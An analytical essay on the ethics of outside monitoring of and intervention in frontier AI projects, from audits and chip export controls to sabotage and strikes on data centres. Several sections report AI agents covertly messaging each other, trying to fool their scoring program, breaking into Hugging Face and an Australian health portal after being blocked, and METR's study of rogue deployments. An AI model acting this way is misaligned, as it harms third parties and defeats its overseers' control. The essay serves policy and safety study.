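# The Ethics of Monitoring or Intervening in Another Actor's AI Development

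## What counts as monitoring or intervention, and who does it?

A small number of companies and state bodies build the most capable AI systems, and many people outside those organisations have a stake in the work. Some of them monitor it, and others try to slow or stop it. The ethical questions are when they may do so, by what means and on whose authority.

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, unpublished evidence and answers to more than two dozen questions about one of Anthropic's risk reports, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the internet company Yandex's six data centres in Russia and forced two of them to shut down completely, Antoniuk reported in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across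 Russia* (2026).

The two acts call for different moral judgments. Anthropic could have refused the review, which did not harm its customers. Yandex had no choice, and its cloud service had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026; people had trouble with email, taxis and payments. A rule that outsiders must never act without the developer's consent would forbid the drones, but also ordinary safety laws, which bind companies whether they agree or not. A rule that outsiders may act whenever an AI project could endanger them would permit drones as well as questions.

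External monitoring is when someone who does not run an AI project gathers information about it, with or without the developer's consent. Intervention is an outsider's attempt to change, slow or stop an AI project. President Zelensky described the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, so on a strict reading they were not an intervention. They still show the effects of force against AI facilities, because the sites reportedly housed the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train its AI models.

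### What there is to watch or stop

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data, measures the error in each output, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

All of this takes many arithmetic operations by a computer. Each operation is one FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The Nvidia H100, a specialised chip that researchers use as a common yardstick, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a real training run might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip about 800 years and ten thousand chips about a month. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they are close together, so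 frontier developers (the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models of their time) gather them in data centres.

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest AI data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements, which it can do without the developer's permission. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, as the top site in November. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching the equivalent of about 760,000 H100 chips by late May 2026.

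Smaller sites are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but warn that this figure rests on a single analysis. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside, though they would need eight years for the run described above. That delay offers less protection over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability.

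A satellite image also doesn't show what the chips are doing. One site can run many jobs for several customers, and a company's most capable model may never reach the public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can stand in for the company's own researchers. The best of the named models scored 54.8 per cent.

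Chips are scarce, heavy and countable, but a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains the weights can easily copy. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates, from data that run to the spring, that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. An outsider who wants to stop a dangerous model therefore has to act before training ends, or at least before others obtain the weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) points out that preventing the model's use becomes very difficult after that.

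The more drastic proposals are mostly concerned with the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect AI smarter than the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s. They think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of human control, probably ending in extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the capacity for a worldwide halt. Someone who accepts their forecast will tolerate far harsher measures against a developer than someone who expects AI to remain a powerful but ordinary technology, and much of the disagreement about intervention comes from disagreement about that forecast.

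### From audits to armed force

The gentlest measure is the consensual audit, in which a developer invites an outsider to check its work. METR's review is one form. Some proposals go further and would give embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company, access like an employee's. A legal reporting duty is mandatory and requires the developer to disclose, for example, what its models can do. Policies range gradually from voluntary to mandatory. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades them on a five-point scale, from not mentioning independent audits, through encouraging them, to requiring them for every high-risk application.

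Spying can gather the information an auditor would ask for without the developer's consent. Barnett and colleagues list it among the ways to oversee AI development. They rate it as technically ready, as they do outside evaluation, but think embedded auditors would still take significant work. There is little public evidence of spying on AI developers. The nearest recent case involves the industry's suppliers. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) reports on hackers with links to China whose targets included American chip companies.

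Licensing and halts are the mildest measures that can stop a training run. A licensing law forbids a run until an authority approves it, and a halt forbids it outright. Both usually depend on a compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which a run must be reported, needs approval, or is illegal. There is little agreement on what that number should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and found that only four specify thresholds. Those four would ban runs above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. By the arithmetic above, reaching the lower level in a month would take a thousand H100s, and reaching the higher one in the same time would take a million.

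An outsider with no authority over the developer can still block its access to things it needs. States usually deny chips through export controls, which restrict the sale or supply of goods, services or know-how abroad. This is feasible because so few firms can make the goods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Sanctions restrict money and trade more broadly, for instance by forbidding banks to handle a developer's payments or cloud companies to rent it computers.

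Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disrupting another actor's project, short of open war. A saboteur might corrupt the training data or attack the software that runs a cooling plant. Some strategists propose a system of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), based on the threat of sabotage.

Armed force against data centres was hypothetical until 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. On 6 April, a US-Israeli strike damaged a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supports Iran's AI platform, according to state media cited in The New Arab's *Iran top university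 struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian academic institutions. A Sharif economics professor quoted in Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026) called the university "a purely academic institution". Whether the university had a military role matters because intentional attacks on places of education could be a war crime, as The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) noted.

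### Five features for comparing them

Consent matters as well as coercion, and it can come from the developer or from the state in which the developer works. A government might accept foreign inspectors by treaty while the company it hosts objects. Legal authority is a separate question, because an act can lack consent and still be lawful. For example, a state that refuses to export chips acts under its own law, even though the foreign buyer had no vote on that law.

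Secrecy makes errors harder to catch. A developer who knows about an order can contest it in court or correct a mistaken fact, but the target of a covert operation can do neither, and the public in the state behind it cannot judge it.

Reversibility matters more here than in most fields because the case for intervening usually rests on a forecast, which may be wrong. An authority can withdraw a halt in a day, though the developer does not get the lost months back. Damage to buildings is harder to reverse. Yandex's repairs will take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*, and experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) thought that restoring the wider set of damaged Russian sites could take months or years. Strikes can also destroy data permanently. Connor Martin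 wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that six months after the Iranian strikes, Amazon concluded it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, though most customers had recovered from backups or copies.

Striking a data centre can harm bystanders because the same site may both train models and run everyday services. Martin notes that two of the Yandex sites did both. The strikes in the Gulf interrupted banking and payments for people with no connection to AI development, as Kahn reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

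The table describes the typical case of each measure. Individual cases can depart from it.

| Measure | Consent | Legal authority | Secrecy | Reversibility | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensual audit | Developer agrees | Contract | Known to the developer; findings may stay private | High | Very low |
| Reporting duty | Not required | Domestic law | Open | High, except for secrets already disclosed | Low |
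| Spying | None | Usually a crime in the target state; disputed in international law | Secret | Low: nobody can un-learn a secret | Low, unless stolen models spread |
| Licensing and halts | Not required at home; by treaty abroad | Domestic law or treaty | Open | High, apart from lost time | Users wait for or lose useful products |
| Denial of chips | None from the buyer | Supplier state's law | Open | High, apart from lost time | Moderate: civilian buyers go without |
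| Sanctions | None | Sanctioning state's law or UN Security Council | Open | Fairly high | Often wide |
| Sabotage | None | Rarely any | Secret or deniable | Varies | Varies; hard to predict |
| Armed force | None | Self-defence or UN Security Council approval | Usually open | Low | High |

Coercion increases from top to bottom, but the other columns don't follow the same order. Spying doesn't interrupt a project, yet it involves less consent and more secrecy than a licensing law that can stop all of a company's training. Broad sanctions on a country may hurt far more people than a few lines of code that spoil one training run. The least coercive measure available is therefore not necessarily the most defensible, and someone who cares most about bystanders will rank the measures differently from someone who cares most about the rule of law.

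### Who acts, and against whom

The developer's home government has the most lawful options. It can require reports, issue licences and order halts, as it does with medicines or aircraft. A foreign state can regulate what a company sells on its territory, but to reach the development work itself it must persuade the home government, withhold something the developer needs, or act without permission. An alliance has the same options with more reach, which matters a lot when the makers of chips and chip-making machines are in different countries. An international body with the power to inspect or stop AI work has so far only been proposed.

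Private actors also take part. Evaluators such as METR see what a developer agrees to show them, while Epoch AI works from the outside without needing developers' permission. Its published list would be as useful to an attacker choosing targets as to an inspector. A company can refuse to sell services to a competitor, lobby for rules that bind the competitor, or illegally steal its secrets. The company also profits when the competitor is delayed, which is a reason to distrust its warnings about danger even when they are sincere.

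Monitoring or intervention often targets somebody other than the developer. Chip makers, cloud companies and universities all have something that an outsider may want to control. Barnett and colleagues also list measures aimed at individuals, such as tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers to make sure they have not joined a secret project. A site's owner and user may also be different actors. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner of the Stargate UAE data centre and OpenAI, an American developer, as its user. Martin reports that Iran has explicitly threatened the site. An attack on it would affect both companies and anyone else who had come to depend on it.

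As of late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. Chinese developers come next and produce the best open-weight models. Martin cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Most of the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, even though it applies a lower size threshold abroad. For nearly every government except those in Washington and Beijing, then, the projects that might endanger its citizens are foreign, and its own licensing rules and orders to halt do not apply to them.

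## What could give outsiders a right to interfere?

A government with no authority over a foreign AI project needs a reason for interfering that doesn't depend on its own laws. The most direct reason is that the project endangers people who had no say in it.

### Risk without consent

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its scientists expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because both forms of lithium in the bomb contributed to the explosion and the scientists had assumed only one would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the fallout poisoned people on downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. None of them had any part in the decision to run the test.

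The argument from risk makes the same complaint about AI:

1. Nobody may expose other people to serious danger unless they consent or the arrangement is fair to them.
2. Some AI projects expose people outside the developer's country to serious danger.
3. Those people have not consented, and they have no vote or court through which to object.
4. So they, or a government acting for them, may take steps to reduce the danger.

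The words about fairness are necessary because a ban on all risk without consent would rule out driving and air travel. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this standard, since nearly everyone a car might hit also depends on roads. An AI project meets it poorly if its investors collect the profits while everybody shares the danger, and better if its medicines and tools reach the people at risk. A developer can therefore weaken the case for interfering by spreading the benefits as well as by reducing the danger.

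In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that a community may forbid risky activities but must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. On that view, outsiders who stop a project may owe the developer compensation, because the project might never have hurt anyone.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running software themselves) broke into other organisations' systems, which is direct evidence that AI projects can harm outsiders.

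The largest case began on 8 July, when OpenAI started a test that tasked tens of thousands of agents with exploiting flaws in target programs. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared tool for installing software, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

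Because of a mistake, many of the agents had received impossible tasks. They looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* gave a simpler explanation, that the agents thought Hugging Face would have the solution. METR considers stealing the answers a lesser motive.

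METR's evidence is good but has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

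The damage was modest. The intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to a company statement quoted by Scientific American, and Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models. An agent also hacked a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). PBS reported Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had entered three other organisations' systems without authorisation, and the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers a fourth case.

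One victim was a foreign government. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked it. The agent got around the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 June. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), OpenAI discovered it in August and told Australian officials on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

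The evidence from the United States is weaker. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had read public information on Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, and that the company found no sign of a break-in. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on an Education Department site. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found agents misusing sites of other federal departments and several states, but could not clearly trace all of this to OpenAI.

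These cases show that a developer's mistake can harm a foreign state, and that the victim may be among the last to know. They support a claim to timely warning, and probably to some inspection of how developers contain their agents. They offer much less support for stopping a training run, because the harm was far less serious than a death. An outsider who wants to stop one still has to rely on forecasts of far worse harm.

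### Why a developer may be unable to stop alone

The race argument explains why developers who believe such forecasts might not stop. If every developer would prefer that all of them stop, but each expects to lose badly by stopping alone, all of them will continue. Only a constraint that binds them all can then bring about the outcome they prefer, so an outsider who imposed one would be serving their interests.

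Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this as a game between two states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose C. In their full model, one state may lead, and neither can be certain who will win.

The mechanism is easier to see in a stripped-down version. Assume that the two states are equally capable, that the loser gets nothing, and that a state racing alone is sure to win unless catastrophe strikes. One state's expected results are then:

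| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Both states do better if both pause (0.5) than if both race (0.425 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from a catastrophe). But a state whose rival is racing gains nothing by pausing, because the danger remains and it gives up its chance of winning. In this version of the model, that is true however large C is. In the full model, a state that pauses may still win, so if C is large enough, it will pause whatever its rival does.

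If its rival pauses, a state does better by racing when C is below about 2.3, meaning it rates catastrophe as less than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. Each state would then break an agreement even if it knew the other was keeping it, so the agreement would hold only if it were enforced. Above 2.3, each would keep to a pause if it were sure the other would too, so reliable verification might be enough. Coercion is therefore most necessary when governments worry least about catastrophe, which is also when they are least likely to accept it.

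The argument also fails if the intervention stops only one competitor. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". An outsider who shuts down one developer may pass the lead to a less careful one.

### When compensation comes too late

Legal systems let people take many risks and make them pay for any damage afterwards. This works if the victims survive, the damage has a price and the person at fault can afford it. None of these conditions would hold after human extinction, and at least the last two would fail after a permanent loss of control over AI. If a project might cause such harm, any action by outsiders has to come beforehand.

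In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and resolving the doubt had required ten more years of study. He thinks the Manhattan Project's leaders might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. Almost everyone whose life they would have risked lived outside the project, and most lived outside the United States.

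In his broader theory, Bostrom compares technological discovery to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial and some mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half lasting over a decade.

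Bostrom argues that states currently can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and that the world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. He adds that motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Some technologies would make the first weakness dangerous by putting mass destruction within anyone's reach. Others would give powerful states strong incentives to use them destructively, and he lists AI as a possible source of that problem.

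He then considers a biological technology so deadly that a single misuse could kill billions. A state that refused to install safeguards, perhaps because it valued its citizens' privacy, would endanger everyone else. He writes that other states "certainly would have ground for complaint", which is much weaker than a right to use force, but he doesn't say what they could do about it.

Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The hypothesis gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that AI could cause irreparable harm, but it is not evidence that any particular project would do so.

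### The case against interfering

Interference overrides someone else's decision. If a democracy debated AI development, accepted the risks and voted to proceed, an outsider that stopped the work would be overruling citizens who could not vote it out. International law's principle of non-intervention protects that choice by forbidding coercion in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself.

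The usual argument for interference is that no state is entitled to decide whether foreigners should face catastrophe. But almost every large policy has some effect abroad, including interest rates and farm subsidies. If any effect were enough to suspend sovereignty, only strong states would keep theirs. Bostrom takes the argument far in his privacy example, where he compares a well-run state that puts freedom first to a failed state that harbours pirates. That comparison is defensible when billions of lives are at stake but would be absurd over a leak of health statistics, so defenders of interference need to set a high threshold of harm.

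Stopping a project can also cause deaths. Roussel and colleagues count breakthroughs in science and medicine among the possible benefits of superintelligence, and Bostrom thinks that halting all technological development would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. A patient who dies waiting for a delayed treatment never consented to the delay, so the argument from risk also applies to the people who intervene.

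Supporters of intervention reply by comparing the lives a halt might lose with the lives it might save. If a two-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved 500,000 lives a year, a million people would die as a result. With a world population of about 8 billion, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in 8,000 would save a million lives on average. On these invented figures, even a small reduction in the risk would justify the halt. Critics can object that the same reasoning would justify almost any harm by appealing to a tiny probability that nobody can check. They can add that a halt saves nobody if the work continues elsewhere, so the calculation should use only the reduction in risk that the halt would actually achieve.

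The 15 per cent figure is very uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys. In one set of data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome on the scale of extinction, while median estimates for extinction itself were around 5 per cent. These surveys measure informed opinion, and there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency.

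Fear of somebody else's project has misled careful people before. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recount in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

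But waiting for certainty has a bias of its own, because proof of the danger may come only when the catastrophe happens. A forecast that a project is safe can also be wrong, as it was when scientists miscalculated the 1954 test. When forecasts conflict, the strongest case is for measures such as inspections, which impose little burden, are easy to withdraw, and produce information that helps settle the disagreement.

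Rivals have reason to suspect that talk of safety is a pretext. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leading state is still more likely to win if both sides pause, so a pause can protect its position. Bostrom concedes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose safeguards on everyone else would be enough. Officials in a rival capital could reasonably hear that as a threat. A selfish motive doesn't make a warning false, but it is a good reason to demand independent evidence. It is also fair to ask whether those calling for limits would accept the same limits and inspections.

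Monitoring can do lasting damage even when it stops nothing. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software scans for preparations for mass destruction. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's annual output. He also warns that despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, and that unpopular people would have nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, there might be no rival system left as evidence that anything better was possible.

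For now, monitoring AI development doesn't require following ordinary people, because inspectors can look for large data centres and count chips. Bostrom considers such targeted controls useful against limited sets of dangers. But as better algorithms reduce the hardware a dangerous model needs, inspectors would have to monitor smaller machines and eventually individual researchers. Bostrom suggests building intrusive systems in advance and leaving them mostly unused, because a danger might appear with only hours or days of warning. He accepts that this could make oppression more likely. A monitoring scheme is easier to defend if its purpose is narrow and its powers expire unless legislators renew them.

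### The unilateralist's curse

Even when every possible intervener is honest and wants only the common good, there is a problem if several of them can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues call it the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

Suppose an intervention would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on a scale where zero means no net effect. Five states each estimate that value, with independent random errors that follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A state acts if its estimate is above zero, which takes an error greater than +1 and has a probability of about 16 per cent. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, so the probability that at least one acts is about 58 per cent.

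Each state is right 84 per cent of the time, and the harmful intervention still happens more often than not. With ten states the figure rises to 82 per cent, and with twenty to 97. The general formula is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where V is the true value, N is the number of states, and F gives the probability that an error falls below a certain size. Nobody in the model is biased or selfish. The trouble is that the most enthusiastic estimate decides for everyone.

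Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the effect. They describe several ways to do this:

- States can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Governments may resist this if the evidence comes from spies, and sometimes spreading the information is itself dangerous.
- A state can assume that it is the most enthusiastic of the group and demand a higher estimate before acting. If the true values of possible interventions also follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two states and 1 for four. With four states and a true value of −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance of a mistaken intervention from about 50 per cent to about 9.
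- States can defer to an existing institution or to a majority vote. In the example with five states, the chance that three or more wrongly favour the intervention is only about 3 per cent. If no vote is possible, a state can ask itself honestly how one would go.

Scientists have restrained themselves in this way before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

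A vote among states is harder to design. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether it should include everyone the decision would affect, even those with no power to carry it out. They also doubt that a state should have a vote if it intends to ignore the result.

The argument can mislead when holding back would be a mistake. In the reverse of the example, an intervention is worth +1 and each of the five states has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any state may act alone, at least one almost certainly will, but if all five must agree, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one blocks the intervention. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes by the five UN Security Council members that hold that power as cases of this problem, although national interests explain some of them.

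Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against publishing them. If institutions already suppress dissent too strongly, more deference makes things worse. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone much more broadly. The 58 per cent chance of a mistake also assumes that the five allies err independently. If they all rely on the same faulty intelligence report, they have in effect made one judgement. The chance of a mistake is then nearer to 16 per cent, but a vote among the five would no longer correct it.

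The same curse applies to developers. If five companies each judge whether a dangerous model is safe enough to train, the most optimistic company decides for the whole world. National laws don't remove the problem, because the country most optimistic about the project is also the most likely to allow it, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. The curse is therefore as much a reason against developing alone as against intervening alone, and the remedy in both cases is to decide jointly.

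### Five tests for a justified intervention

A justified intervention should pass the five tests below. They resemble just war theory's conditions for using force, but they also apply to inspections and export controls.

1. **Is the danger serious and credible?** The intervener should be able to explain how the project would harm outsiders and offer evidence that people with no stake in the outcome can check. The more drastic the measure, the stronger that evidence should be. The intrusions of 2026 are strong evidence of weak containment. They are poor evidence that any one training run would end in catastrophe.

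2. **Is the measure likely to succeed?** Success means less danger overall, so the intervener has to predict what the other developers will do next. If they would reach the same point a few months later with less care, stopping one of them fails this test.

3. **Is there a less harmful way to achieve the same result?** Australia's complaint was that it learned of the intrusion too late, and a duty to report intrusions within days would deal with that directly. Cutting off OpenAI's supply of chips would punish the company and its customers without getting the warning to Canberra any sooner.

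4. **Are the costs proportionate to the harm prevented?** The costs include delayed treatments, losses to bystanders, retaliation, and powers of surveillance that may outlast the danger. The intervener should count them even when they fall on foreigners, and should be prepared to compensate people whom it stopped by mistake.

5. **Does the intervener have proper authority?** Australia needs nobody's permission to protect its own servers or to demand an explanation from a company whose software broke into them. Stopping work in another country calls for a decision by more than one government, under political control that reaches the intervener too. The people at risk from the project should have a voice in that decision, and so should those who would lose by its end. A single veto should not automatically settle the matter, because it may be the mistaken judgement.

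## Should outsiders be able to inspect and halt a company's AI work?

Inspection is easier to justify than a halt, but much depends on who controls the inspection. A company that invites its inspectors can also dismiss them, and inspectors who find something alarming may have no power to act on it. During 2026 the leading American developers let outsiders see much more of their work than before, almost entirely by choice, while politicians argued over whether to require inspection and whether anyone should be able to order a halt.

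### What evaluators can see

The simplest outside test needs only a paying customer's access. The evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and studies the results. This can show that a model can do something dangerous, but it reveals little about what models do inside the company, where they may work with fewer safeguards and closer to sensitive systems. To judge that, an evaluator needs unreleased models, internal documents and candid conversations with staff.

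METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reports on a pilot of outside inspection at four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers). Each also shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.

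METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies might try to set up a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working although no person knows about it or has allowed it, and whether they would be able to. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could leave the exercise silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact what they had shared, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that it depends on good relations with developers and that this affected how hard it pushed back. It left out some unflattering claims that were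 neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, test models before release under agreements with developers. The newsletter Superintelligence reported new American agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a British one with Microsoft that is broader than the company's American one. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American body's predecessor in 2024. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. But a developer may decline to sign, and according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), President Trump's executive order on AI did not make testing mandatory.

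*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. They want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff and direct contact with the board. Even full access has limits, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently otherwise.

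### Amodei's embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

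His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators come first because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Access to training matters because a company can, even by accident, teach a model to do well on safety tests without making it safer. The finished model's scores would look the same as those of a model that had become safer.

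Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members worked in company offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

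The limits of these terms became clear three weeks later. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

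By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. The terms had let the company veto the whole review or redact any part. But the reviewers relied on a single internal report. Evaluators who see more secrets can reach better-founded conclusions but can publish a smaller share of their reasons, so the public has to trust them more.

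There is still a good reason to redact here, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could intensify the race that worries the evaluators. It would be better to give the full evidence to an outside body that can keep it secret, such as a government institute or a second evaluator, and publish the shorter version. Someone other than the company could then check the conclusion against the evidence.

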